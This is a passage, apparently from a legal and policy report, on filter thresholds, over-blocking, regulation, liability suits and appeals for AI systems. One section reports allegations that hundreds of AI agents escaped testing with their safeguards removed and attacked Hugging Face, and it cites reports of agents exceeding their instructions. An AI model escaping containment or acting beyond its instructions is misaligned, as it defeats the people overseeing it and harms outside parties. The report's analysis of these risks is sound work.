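The three filter settings compared earlier show how much room this leaves companies. With 100 harmful requests in a million, the strict setting had a recall of 95 percent and a precision of about 0.2 percent. The loose one had a recall of 70 percent and a precision of about 6.5 percent. A company could defend either as a balance. Matching against a database of known images should be far more precise than either setting, so the vagueness matters less for hash matching than it would for a filter that has to judge new material.

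Ofcom is now extending the codes in that direction. In May 2026 it decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images shared without consent (Ofcom, *Statement*, 2026). Murray's ministerial statement of November 16, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), adds hash matching for terrorist material and a new code on detecting child abuse images that nobody has identified before. Parliament has 40 days to object, so the new code isn't yet in force. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using such technology against more kinds of harm.

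An earlier draft of the package would also have had some larger platforms look for tools to detect fraud and adopt any that met Ofcom's criteria. Smith (2025), a lawyer who writes about internet law, objected in *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures* that Ofcom described a process for evaluating and configuring the tools but set no concrete parameters. Smith argues that human rights law requires rules that restrict speech to be clear and certain. Ofcom's approach lets services adapt a filter to their own traffic, but makes it hard for a user or a court to say that a particular setting is too strict.

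A separate British power comes closer to a legal accuracy standard. Ofcom will be able to order a service to use accredited technology against terrorist or child abuse content. It gave the government its final advice on this in May 2026. A minister must then approve and publish minimum standards of accuracy, and Ofcom or a body it appoints will accredit tools that meet them.

### An error rate "as low as possible"

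In 2021, the EU also addressed accuracy in a regulation on scanning private messages for child abuse material. It allowed messaging services to scan voluntarily if their technology kept errors to the lowest possible rate and they promptly corrected the consequences of any mistakes. The services chose their own settings and had to report their error rates. The regulation was a stopgap until lawmakers could agree on a permanent one.

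A duty to make as few errors as possible gives little guidance, because reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. When harmful messages are rare, a rule that only counted errors would favour switching the filter off.

Lawmakers who want to set a numerical accuracy requirement have to choose what it measures. A minimum precision, meaning the share of removals that are correct, would be unfair to services with little harmful traffic, because the same filter has lower precision when less of the traffic is harmful. Attackers can also raise a platform's precision. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 uploads, 100 of them wrongly. If bots then post 9,000 obvious pirate copies and the filter removes them all, the share of wrongful removals falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, even though the same 100 uploads were wrongly removed.

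The table compares who chooses a filter's setting under each rule and who checks the choice.

| Rule | Who chooses | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17 | The platform | Courts, if someone sues |
| German copyright limits | Parliament for short extracts, the platform for the rest | Human reviewers for single complaints, then courts |
| EU temporary scanning rules | The messaging service | Data protection authorities |
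| Ofcom's codes | The service | Ofcom |
| UK accredited technology | A minister, for minimum accuracy | Ofcom or a body it appoints |

It is harder to find out whether any of these checks reduced over-blocking. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, reports that critics of the British law say over-removal is built into it, while supporters say it hasn't made any real difference, but neither claim measures over-blocking. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, but it doesn't specify how to calculate them, so companies are difficult to compare.

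### Matching each error to its source

*Improving Right Holders' and Platforms' Incentives to Design Automated Filtering* (Englisch, 2025) compares the economic effects of measures discussed by scholars and lawmakers for copyright filters. Englisch finds that, without regulation, right holders try too hard to stop infringing uploads and do too little to prevent wrongful blocks, while platforms invest too little in filtering.

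He proposes assigning liability for each error according to its cause. Right holders would be liable for wrongful blocks caused by careless mistakes in the reference database, as in the NASA case. Platforms would be liable for careless mistakes in analysing uploads, such as a false match between two similar recordings. A platform could avoid liability by meeting minimum requirements, which regulators would update as they learned more. It would also have to involve representatives of the affected groups in designing its filtering policy.

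Under this proposal, unlike the German law, both kinds of error could cost a platform money. It also puts the cost of a bad database on the people who can correct it most easily. But the analysis is theoretical, and someone would still have to set the minimum requirements.

### Would this work for AI filters?

Copyright filters and hash matching compare new material with a list of items that someone has already judged protected or illegal, so the software only has to recognise a copy. Most AI filters have no such list, because users can phrase a dangerous request in countless ways. But Anthropic, for example, already matches uploaded files against known child abuse images, so a rule like Ofcom's could apply to that part of its filtering with few changes.

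The new British code on unidentified abuse images is a closer comparison, since it also relies on software to classify new material. But an abuse image is illegal whoever uploads it, while the pesticide question in the earlier example could come from a doctor or a poisoner. To test the filter, a regulator would have to label that question either harmful or harmless. The people who write the labels would then decide much of what the filter blocks.

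The Court of Justice's approach to doubtful cases would also have very different effects depending on the type of harm. If developers had to block only plainly harmful requests, a filter for insults or violent scenes might work well. But for biological weapons, the plainly harmful requests may be the least worrying, because skilled attackers can make theirs look like ordinary research.

Germany's limits on length have no obvious equivalent for AI filters. A 15-second clip rarely replaces a film, but one sentence might supply the missing step in making a poison. The flag would transfer better, since a user whose request was blocked could state a lawful purpose and get the answer, but would lose this option after repeated misuse. This would suit requests where a mistake does limited damage, such as a historian's questions about a massacre. It wouldn't suit requests about weapons, because a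 developer can't take back instructions. Germany's exception for live sports allows stricter blocking for the same reason, since a later correction would come too late.

Englisch's division of liability could also apply to AI filters. Some of them depend on what a deployer says about its users, as copyright filters depend on right holders' files. A hospital could bear the loss if it carelessly vouched for someone who wasn't on its staff, and the developer could bear the loss if its classifier blocked a doctor whom the hospital had properly verified.

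A regulator could also set limits for both kinds of error on a secret test, so that developers couldn't train their filters on the answers. The test would need harmless questions from biologists, nurses and security workers as well as from ordinary users, with a separate limit for each group, because a filter that wrongly blocks few questions on average can still block most of one profession's work. The regulator would have to run the test at the threshold the developer actually used, since a filter that passes at one setting may fail at another. Even then, passing would show only how the filter handled the attacks in the test, and attackers would keep inventing new ones.

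Regulators would also have to work faster than they do now. Ofcom had published its proposals for the latest British codes by August 2025, but the codes didn't reach Parliament until 15 months later. Anthropic changed the filters on Fable 5 three times in the three months after its launch. A regulator that had to approve every change would delay improvements such as the August update to the biology filter. It could instead let developers change their filters as long as each new version passed the test.

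## Who is liable today when harm gets through?

American law has no settled rule about who pays when an AI company's safeguards miss something dangerous. Victims mostly sue the developer, arguing that it was careless or sold a defective product. In the EU, companies will be liable for many injuries caused by defective AI products marketed after 9 December 2026, even if nobody was careless. Businesses can pass these losses to each other by contract, but they usually can't take away an injured stranger's rights that way.

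### Does Section 230 protect what a model writes?

Section 230's immunity covers only information that someone else provides, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider. A developer whose model writes a new answer therefore looks more like an author than the owner of a message board. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*.

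Developers can reply that the user supplied the prompt and that the model learned from other people's writing. This argument is most convincing when a model quotes a web page and much weaker when it writes instructions that exist nowhere else.

Not all developers have relied on Section 230. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. OpenAI did raise Section 230 in *Raine v. OpenAI*, along with several other defences.

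### Chatbots as products

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

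The judge let Garcia pursue Google too, on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. A company that provides only the underlying model could face the same kind of claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict or appeal, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

In *Raine*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent, and that no flag ended the conversation or alerted anyone. If that is right, a lower threshold would have changed nothing, because OpenAI hadn't connected the scores to any action that could have helped him.

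OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged the user to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. In November 2026, the company still faced lawsuits over delusions and suicides, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

The suits over Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, concern a filter that would have been easier to set. In January 2026, Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York because Grok had made sexualised images of her from ordinary photographs. She argued that Grok's design was unreasonably dangerous. That same week, X, the social network where people were using Grok, announced measures to stop the model from editing real people into revealing clothes. A strict filter on such requests would block very few legitimate ones, so xAI would have trouble arguing that over-blocking made the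 precaution unreasonable.

### How a design-defect claim would examine a threshold

A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous. In many states, the victim has to show that a safer alternative was available at a reasonable cost. For a filter, the alternative might be a lower threshold, a better classifier or a different response to a flag.

California's test comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 case about a loader that tipped over. A jury can ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or it can weigh the design's risks against its benefits. When it weighs them, it considers how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for consumers. For a filter, those disadvantages would include over-blocking.

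Under *Barker*, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. A developer would need evidence of how many harmless requests a stricter filter would have blocked and how much those blocks would have harmed users. Developers already test how often their filters refuse harmless requests, but this rule gives them a reason to estimate the resulting harm to users too.

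A threshold can also become harder to defend when a better response to flags appears. In the earlier comparison of three settings, a developer could justify the middle one because the strict one prevented $50,000 more harm per million requests but cost harmless users an extra $80,000. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them could cut the cost of a wrongful block to 50 cents. The strict setting would then prevent the same extra $50,000 of harm while costing harmless users only about $5,000 more than the middle setting does with refusals. A victim could then argue that the middle setting was defective, as long as the weaker model gave attackers little help.

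The victim still has to prove that the safer design would probably have prevented the injury, which is difficult if the attacker could have tried again. In the earlier example of 100 attackers with up to ten attempts each, about 65 get through at the middle setting and 40 at the strict one. The strict filter would have stopped 25 of the 65, or 38 percent. If courts knew only these averages, all 65 victims would lose, because none could show that the strict filter would probably have protected them. The developer holds the logs of the attackers' actual requests, which could identify the 25.

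### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but hadn't told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but didn't refer it, because they didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral. The suits are therefore mainly about what OpenAI did after its classifier detected the account.

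| Decision | OpenAI's standard in June 2025 | Outcome | Change described in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the account | An automated threshold, which the letter doesn't give | Flagged | A promise to reassess the thresholds periodically |
| Ban the account | A violation of the usage policies | Banned | A promise to get better at detecting banned users who return |
| Tell the police | An imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | Not referred | The user no longer has to have discussed a target, means and timing |

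The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public, although it had a system for detecting people who come back after a ban.

Edelson, a law firm campaigning against OpenAI over the case, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the first account and some wanted to contact the police, citing the Wall Street Journal. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that some of the lawsuits allege the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, and that OpenAI denies this.

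Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia filed its own suit in California in September, arguing that one phone call could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

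OpenAI has asked the US court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that British Columbia's courts are better placed to hear them. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the case involves the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun laws. A dismissal on this ground wouldn't decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The company has lost a bid to keep the shooter's chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

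The victims will first have to show that OpenAI owed them a duty. People in the US generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, with some exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chatbot company isn't a therapist and knows most of its users far less well, but OpenAI's staff had read this user's messages and judged them serious enough for a ban.

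If there was a duty, a court would have to judge the referral threshold much as it would judge a filter's. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict standard, the company refers 50 accounts to the police, including one of the five; under a looser one, it refers 1,000, including four. The looser standard identifies three more attackers, but the company also refers 947 more people who would have hurt nobody, or about 316 for each additional attacker. If the police stop only one in ten of the attackers they hear about, that is more than 3,000 for each additional attack prevented.

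Many people would still accept that trade to prevent a school shooting. But a police visit can frighten or endanger the person visited, and users may stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues for more openness about how companies make these decisions instead of more reports to the police.

OpenAI says it would refer the same account today. Victims may want to use that statement as proof that the old standard was too high, but US federal courts generally don't allow improvements made after an injury as evidence of negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix problems. The date of the change matters. The letter, written 16 days after the shooting, says the company began refining its criteria "several months ago". If the new criteria were in place before February 10, the rule wouldn't exclude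 them, and the victims could also ask why OpenAI hadn't rechecked old bans. Global News asked the company exactly when it had made the changes and didn't get an answer.

### *California v. OpenAI Foundation*

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. Bonta accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing or omitting safeguards during testing, missing signs that the agents had escaped, and misleading the public about its precautions. He also alleges that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

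These are allegations, and the case has barely begun. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The safeguards were off in this case, as they were on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and no outside user was trying to get past a filter. A court therefore wouldn't have to choose between two thresholds. It could ask whether a company may test such a model without its usual protections and, if so, what else the company must do to contain the model.

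California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither claim requires a particular victim to prove a loss. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. It also wants civil penalties, which under the unfair competition law can reach $2,500 per violation and go to the government. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

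If California wins, the court's order could work like regulation, with a judge deciding which safeguards OpenAI must keep on. California also argues in its complaint that people who use computers shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. That argument is strong under the least-cost-avoider approach, because OpenAI could contain its own test more cheaply than every company on the internet could prepare for an escape.

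### State rules on dividing fault

Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. If a court found a developer 70 percent at fault for a $100,000 loss and a deployer 30 percent, the developer would owe $70,000 and the deployer $30,000. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule covers only claims under the state's antidiscrimination law about important decisions that automated technology materially influenced. The rule could apply when hiring software unfairly rejects an applicant, but not when a chatbot helps someone commit a poisoning.

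California's rule covers many more kinds of harm but only removes one defense. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the system caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

A developer might revive part of the autonomy defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reply in *Law at the Speed of AI* that only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. On this view, reports of agents exceeding their instructions make similar harm foreseeable, even if nobody can predict what a particular agent will do.

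Deployers have tried a version of the autonomy defence too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds, and the customer relied on it. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

Jurors might blame an AI system even if the company can't do so in court. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 people in the US, recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other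 three.

About 36 percent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. When they had to reassign that blame, they moved some of it to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 percent), instead of giving it all to the deployer.

Three participants began with the same division of fault in the manuscript case: 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. The table shows how they reassigned it and what the deployer would owe if the victim had lost $100,000.

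| Second answer (victim / deployer / user) | Deployer owes if each party pays only its own share | Deployer owes if the victim can collect everything from it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The last column shows joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full award from any one of the parties at fault. That party can then try to recover the others' shares. The rule matters most when the user can't pay. In the last row, the victim would then get $30,000 without the rule and $75,000 with it. But the rule doesn't restore what the victim loses when jurors shift the AI's blame to the victim.

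The 73 percent figure may overstate the problem because it includes the second row, where the participant only scaled up everyone's original share to reach a total of 100. When the researchers allowed for such scaling, the figure fell to 27 percent, or 26 of 95 answers. The higher figure is a problem only if the deployer should absorb all of the AI's blame. Employers generally answer for their employees' mistakes, which is an argument for treating deployers the same way, but US law hasn't adopted that rule for AI. The study also had no comparison group that repeated the task with the AI system still on the list, so some participants may have changed their minds.

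Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for deployers and users who were careless with generative AI. One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the last part of the experiment, they explained legal rules to participants and showed them how their answers affected the payments. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a legal cutoff that changed who could collect, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who hadn't been told the rules. Across all the rules, final answers favoured the victim about 4 percentage points more often.

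Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and have to agree with each other, while these participants read short descriptions alone. The participants also didn't know which parties could afford to pay. The study treated the developer and the deployer as one party because companies can divide losses between themselves by contract. Its results therefore don't show how a jury would divide fault between a company that built a filter and a hospital that relied on it.

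### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, which date from 1985 and left it unclear whether software counted as a product. A model released this summer would usually fall outside the new law, unless its maker later modified it substantially.

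A filter isn't automatically defective because it misses a dangerous request. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts have to consider its reasonably foreseeable use and misuse, and whether it keeps learning after release. They can't call it defective only because a better version came out later. A court would still have to decide how many dangerous requests a reasonably safe filter may let through, so the threshold matters under this form of strict liability too.

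Developers can be liable for models that other companies build into their products. If a defective component makes a product unsafe, the victim can claim from the makers of both, and each can be liable for the full amount. A company that sells a medical app could therefore be sued along with the developer of its model. The developer's liability also stays the same if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

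The directive helps victims get evidence and prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence it holds, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. For a filter, the disclosed evidence might include the score the filter gave the request that got through and the developer's tests of other thresholds.

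The directive covers only some losses, as these examples show.

| Loss | Covered if a defect caused it? |
|---|---|
| A neighbour's injury from a poison | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Family photos that an AI agent deletes | Yes |
| Money a fraudster persuades someone to send | No, because it is a purely financial loss |
| A company's files, destroyed in a cyberattack | No, because only individuals can claim |
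| A researcher's time after a wrongful block | No |

A developer selling in Europe could therefore owe damages for an injury its filter failed to prevent, but nothing under this directive for blocking harmless work. This gives it a reason to make the filter too strict, as in the earlier model where the developer paid only for misses.

It is also somewhat unclear whether the directive covers harmful advice. Its introduction classes software as a product but excludes information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a dangerous health tip didn't make a newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's answer. The better reply is probably that the victim is complaining about the software that produced the answer and failed to filter it. The judge in *Garcia* similarly separated the app's design from the ideas it expressed.

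The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume that a company's carelessness had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after lawmakers failed to agree. Victims of fraud and other purely financial losses therefore still depend on each country's liability rules.

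### What contracts can and can't move

Developers and deployers use three main contract terms to divide losses. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. A cap limits what one side can owe the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. A usage policy lists forbidden uses, and a deployer that allows one of them may have to pay for the consequences.

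These terms can leave a loss with the company least able to pay it. In the earlier case of the garden shop whose chatbot helped a stranger poison a neighbour, suppose the neighbour's loss is $500,000 and a jury finds the poisoner 50 percent at fault, the developer 30 percent and the shop 20 percent. The poisoner has no money, and the shop has $60,000. If the law makes each party pay only its own share, the developer owes $150,000 and the shop owes $100,000. The neighbour would collect $210,000 in total.

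An indemnity can reduce what an injured person receives even though it doesn't bind them. Suppose the shop had agreed to indemnify the developer. The neighbour never signed that contract, so the developer still has to pay the $150,000. It can then demand the same amount from the shop, which now owes $250,000 and goes bankrupt. If the developer and the neighbour rank equally as creditors, the neighbour gets only $24,000 from the shop instead of $60,000.

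The indemnity also weakens the developer's reason to improve its filter, as long as its customers can pay. The developer would recover little from a small customer like the shop and still bear most of its own share, but it could recover far more from a large bank. Its incentive to fix a classifier therefore depends partly on who buys the model, although the same classifier may protect everyone.

Under the new EU directive, companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, but they can still agree among themselves who reimburses whom. For example, a small software company and the larger maker of the final product can agree that the maker won't recover damages from the software company, so the maker bears the loss.

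Users are in a weaker position than strangers because they have accepted the company's terms. OpenAI's late-2024 terms for individuals capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was higher. Courts don't always enforce such limits, especially when someone has been physically injured. Usage policies can also help a company defend itself. In *Raine*, OpenAI cited the teenager's violations of its terms.

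Someone harmed by another person's request may also be a customer who has accepted the AI company's terms on where disputes are heard. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing chatbot had confused him with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name. He had accepted Microsoft's terms as a user of its services, and in October 2024 the court put his case on hold and sent it to private arbitration. xAI responded to St. Clair's suit by suing her in Texas, where its terms require users to bring disputes. When a billion people have accounts with AI companies, many of the third parties whom a filter fails to protect will already have accepted such terms.

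## What can someone who is wrongly blocked do about it?

If a filter blocks a harmless request, the user can reword it, switch to another model or apply for looser filters. They can rarely get compensation. European law gives social media users a right to an explanation and an appeal, but it's unclear how far that right extends to questions a chatbot won't answer.

### Why the law gives so little

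Tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts, mostly forbids harming others and rarely requires helping them. A pharmacist generally isn't liable for refusing to answer a stranger's question about poisons, and a developer whose filter blocks the same question is in a similar position.

An exception covers people who start to help someone and leave them worse off. A hospital might argue that it gave up other sources of advice because it relied on a developer's assistant, and that a block then delayed treatment. The hospital would have to prove that the delay injured the patient, which would be hard if the doctor could have phoned a poison centre.

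Most blocked users lose only time or money, which makes a legal claim even harder to win. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship couldn't use it for two weeks. The US Supreme Court held that the charterer couldn't recover its losses from the dock, because the ship belonged to someone else. A laboratory that loses two weeks to a filter has an even weaker case, because the filter didn't physically damage anything.

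The remaining option is contract law, but the developer writes the contract. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* let the company restrict content, limit features or close accounts when it becomes aware of violations. Its usage policies, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' terms, also let it withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service or other people. A mistaken block may therefore not breach the contract, and if it does, the terms may cap what the company owes. In the US, the immunity for filter makers described earlier could also defeat a claim.

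A large customer, unlike a student, can negotiate better terms, such as a credit whenever the filter blocks more than 1 percent of its doctors' questions.

### Consumer and discrimination law

EU consumer law entitles people who pay for a digital service to one that performs as they can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the company has to fix it, and if that fails, the customer can ask for a lower price or cancel. But the sums are small. If a filter wrongly sends a tenth of a customer's requests to a model worth half as much, a $20-a-month subscription loses 5 percent of its value, and the customer could claim $1 a month. The rules also protect only people acting outside their work, which excludes most of the biologists and programmers whom filters block.

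American law gives users less protection over the quality of a service, but it prohibits deceptive business practices. A hidden restriction is therefore legally riskier than a visible fallback, although a company can argue that it disclosed the restriction in a technical document, as Anthropic could have over Fable 5.

Discrimination law might help when a filter makes more mistakes with one group. The main US statute against racial discrimination in contracts requires proof of intent, which someone wrongly blocked by a filter could rarely provide. EU law on racial and ethnic equality also covers neutral practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the company can justify them. If a filter blocked 1 percent of harmless questions in Dutch and 4 percent in Turkish, a Turkish speaker in the Netherlands might have a case. But users don't know a filter's error rates, and the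 law generally doesn't protect people from discrimination based on occupation, such as being a virologist or security researcher.

### Which AI services the Digital Services Act covers

The EU's Digital Services Act creates three rights that could matter to blocked users.

| Right | Who has to provide it |
|---|---|
| A statement of reasons | Hosting services of any size, which store information for users |
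| A free internal complaint | Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public |
| Access to an outside dispute body | Online platforms |

Very small companies are exempt from the last two. According to Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, a statement of reasons has to explain which law or contract term the company relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to appeal. A company must give one when it hides a user's content, stops their payments, or suspends their account or part of the service.

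ChatGPT doesn't fit neatly into these categories. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the EU designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September, more than four times the 45 million needed for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights. Those risks could include over-blocking, but the assessments don't resolve individual complaints.

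The designation may not cover ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on the search function and leaves the status of the chat function open. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the custom chatbots they build. If they are right, OpenAI would have to give users reasons for some restrictions. But a refusal to answer doesn't hide the user's question from anyone, so a blocked user would probably have to argue that the filter had suspended part of the service.

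OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, its catalogue of custom chatbots, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. It says users can file internal complaints about "certain moderation decisions," so someone whose public chatbot OpenAI takes down has a much clearer right to appeal than a nurse who can't get an answer about a toxic dose.

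### What appeals find

Users who appeal often win. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that social media and other online platforms reversed about 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally in the Act's first two years.

Outside reviewers reverse even more. Appeals Centre Europe is a dispute body that handles complaints about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. The table, based on its *Transparency Report* (2026), shows the cases from April 2025 to March 2026 in which its staff saw the disputed content.

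| Complaint | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed my content | Nearly 600 | 52 percent |
| The platform suspended my account | Fewer than 150 | 35 percent |
| The platform left harmful content up | More than 2,100 | 63 percent |

These figures show that platforms make many mistakes that a careful reader can find, both in removing content and in leaving it up. They aren't error rates for all moderation, because people mostly appeal when they think they'll win.

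In 72 percent of all its decisions, the centre never saw the content because the platform didn't send it. It then decided for the user by default, so these decisions don't show whether the platform was wrong. The centre's decisions aren't binding, and it often doesn't learn whether a platform has followed them. Its decisions took 65 days on average, which might be acceptable for a deleted photograph but is too slow for a doctor with a poisoned patient.

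Appeals of this kind would also fail to correct much of the over-blocking by AI filters. The centre asks only whether a platform followed its own rules, so a vaccine researcher would lose an appeal if the developer's rules restricted all professional virology.

### What companies offer instead

Chatbots usually have a feedback button, which may help the developer improve a later version but doesn't get the user an answer. Formal appeals mostly concern accounts. OpenAI includes an appeal link in the email that announces a temporary suspension, and it aims to review complaints and appeals from users in Britain within 10 business days. OpenAI says it "may" notify people of the reasons when it takes action against them.

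Users' accounts suggest that these routes can fail, although they give only one side. In *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a blocked request for a fashion image. The notice gave a category, "sexual", and a reference number to send to the help centre, where the user found no way to appeal. In another post, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter says OpenAI closed their account after they pasted in the résumés of candidates for security jobs. The reply to their appeal looked like a template and ruled out further appeals.

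### Applying for looser filters

Verified access is more useful to people whose work a filter repeatedly interrupts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers, Blue for defence and Red for more advanced work.

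| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Lowest tier only, with a paid plan | Lower tier only, with a paid plan |
| Proof of identity | Government photo ID, possibly a live selfie | Government ID and "know your customer" checks |
| Account security | Multi-factor login, keys for automated access replaced weekly | For individuals, a physical security key |
| Data | Anthropic keeps it, unless the organisation has an exemption | Approval doesn't include an exemption from data retention |
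| Serving outside customers | Needs separate approval | Not allowed under Daybreak |
| After a refusal | Can reapply after seven days | Support staff can't override or explain the decision |

The identity checks for OpenAI's individual applicants come from Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks. Red Team Access decisions currently take longer because of high demand. Anthropic sets no target for Specialized Access, whose applicants it reviews with the US government. OpenAI's guide to Daybreak gives no target.

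Anthropic offers individuals more than OpenAI does. Anthropic's lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2, its strongest public model with looser safeguards. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, so an independent researcher who wants looser filters from OpenAI has to use an older model.

Both companies leave out some people with legitimate work. Anthropic excludes users of its free plan from every tier, and it excludes freelance penetration testers from the tier that covers their work. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

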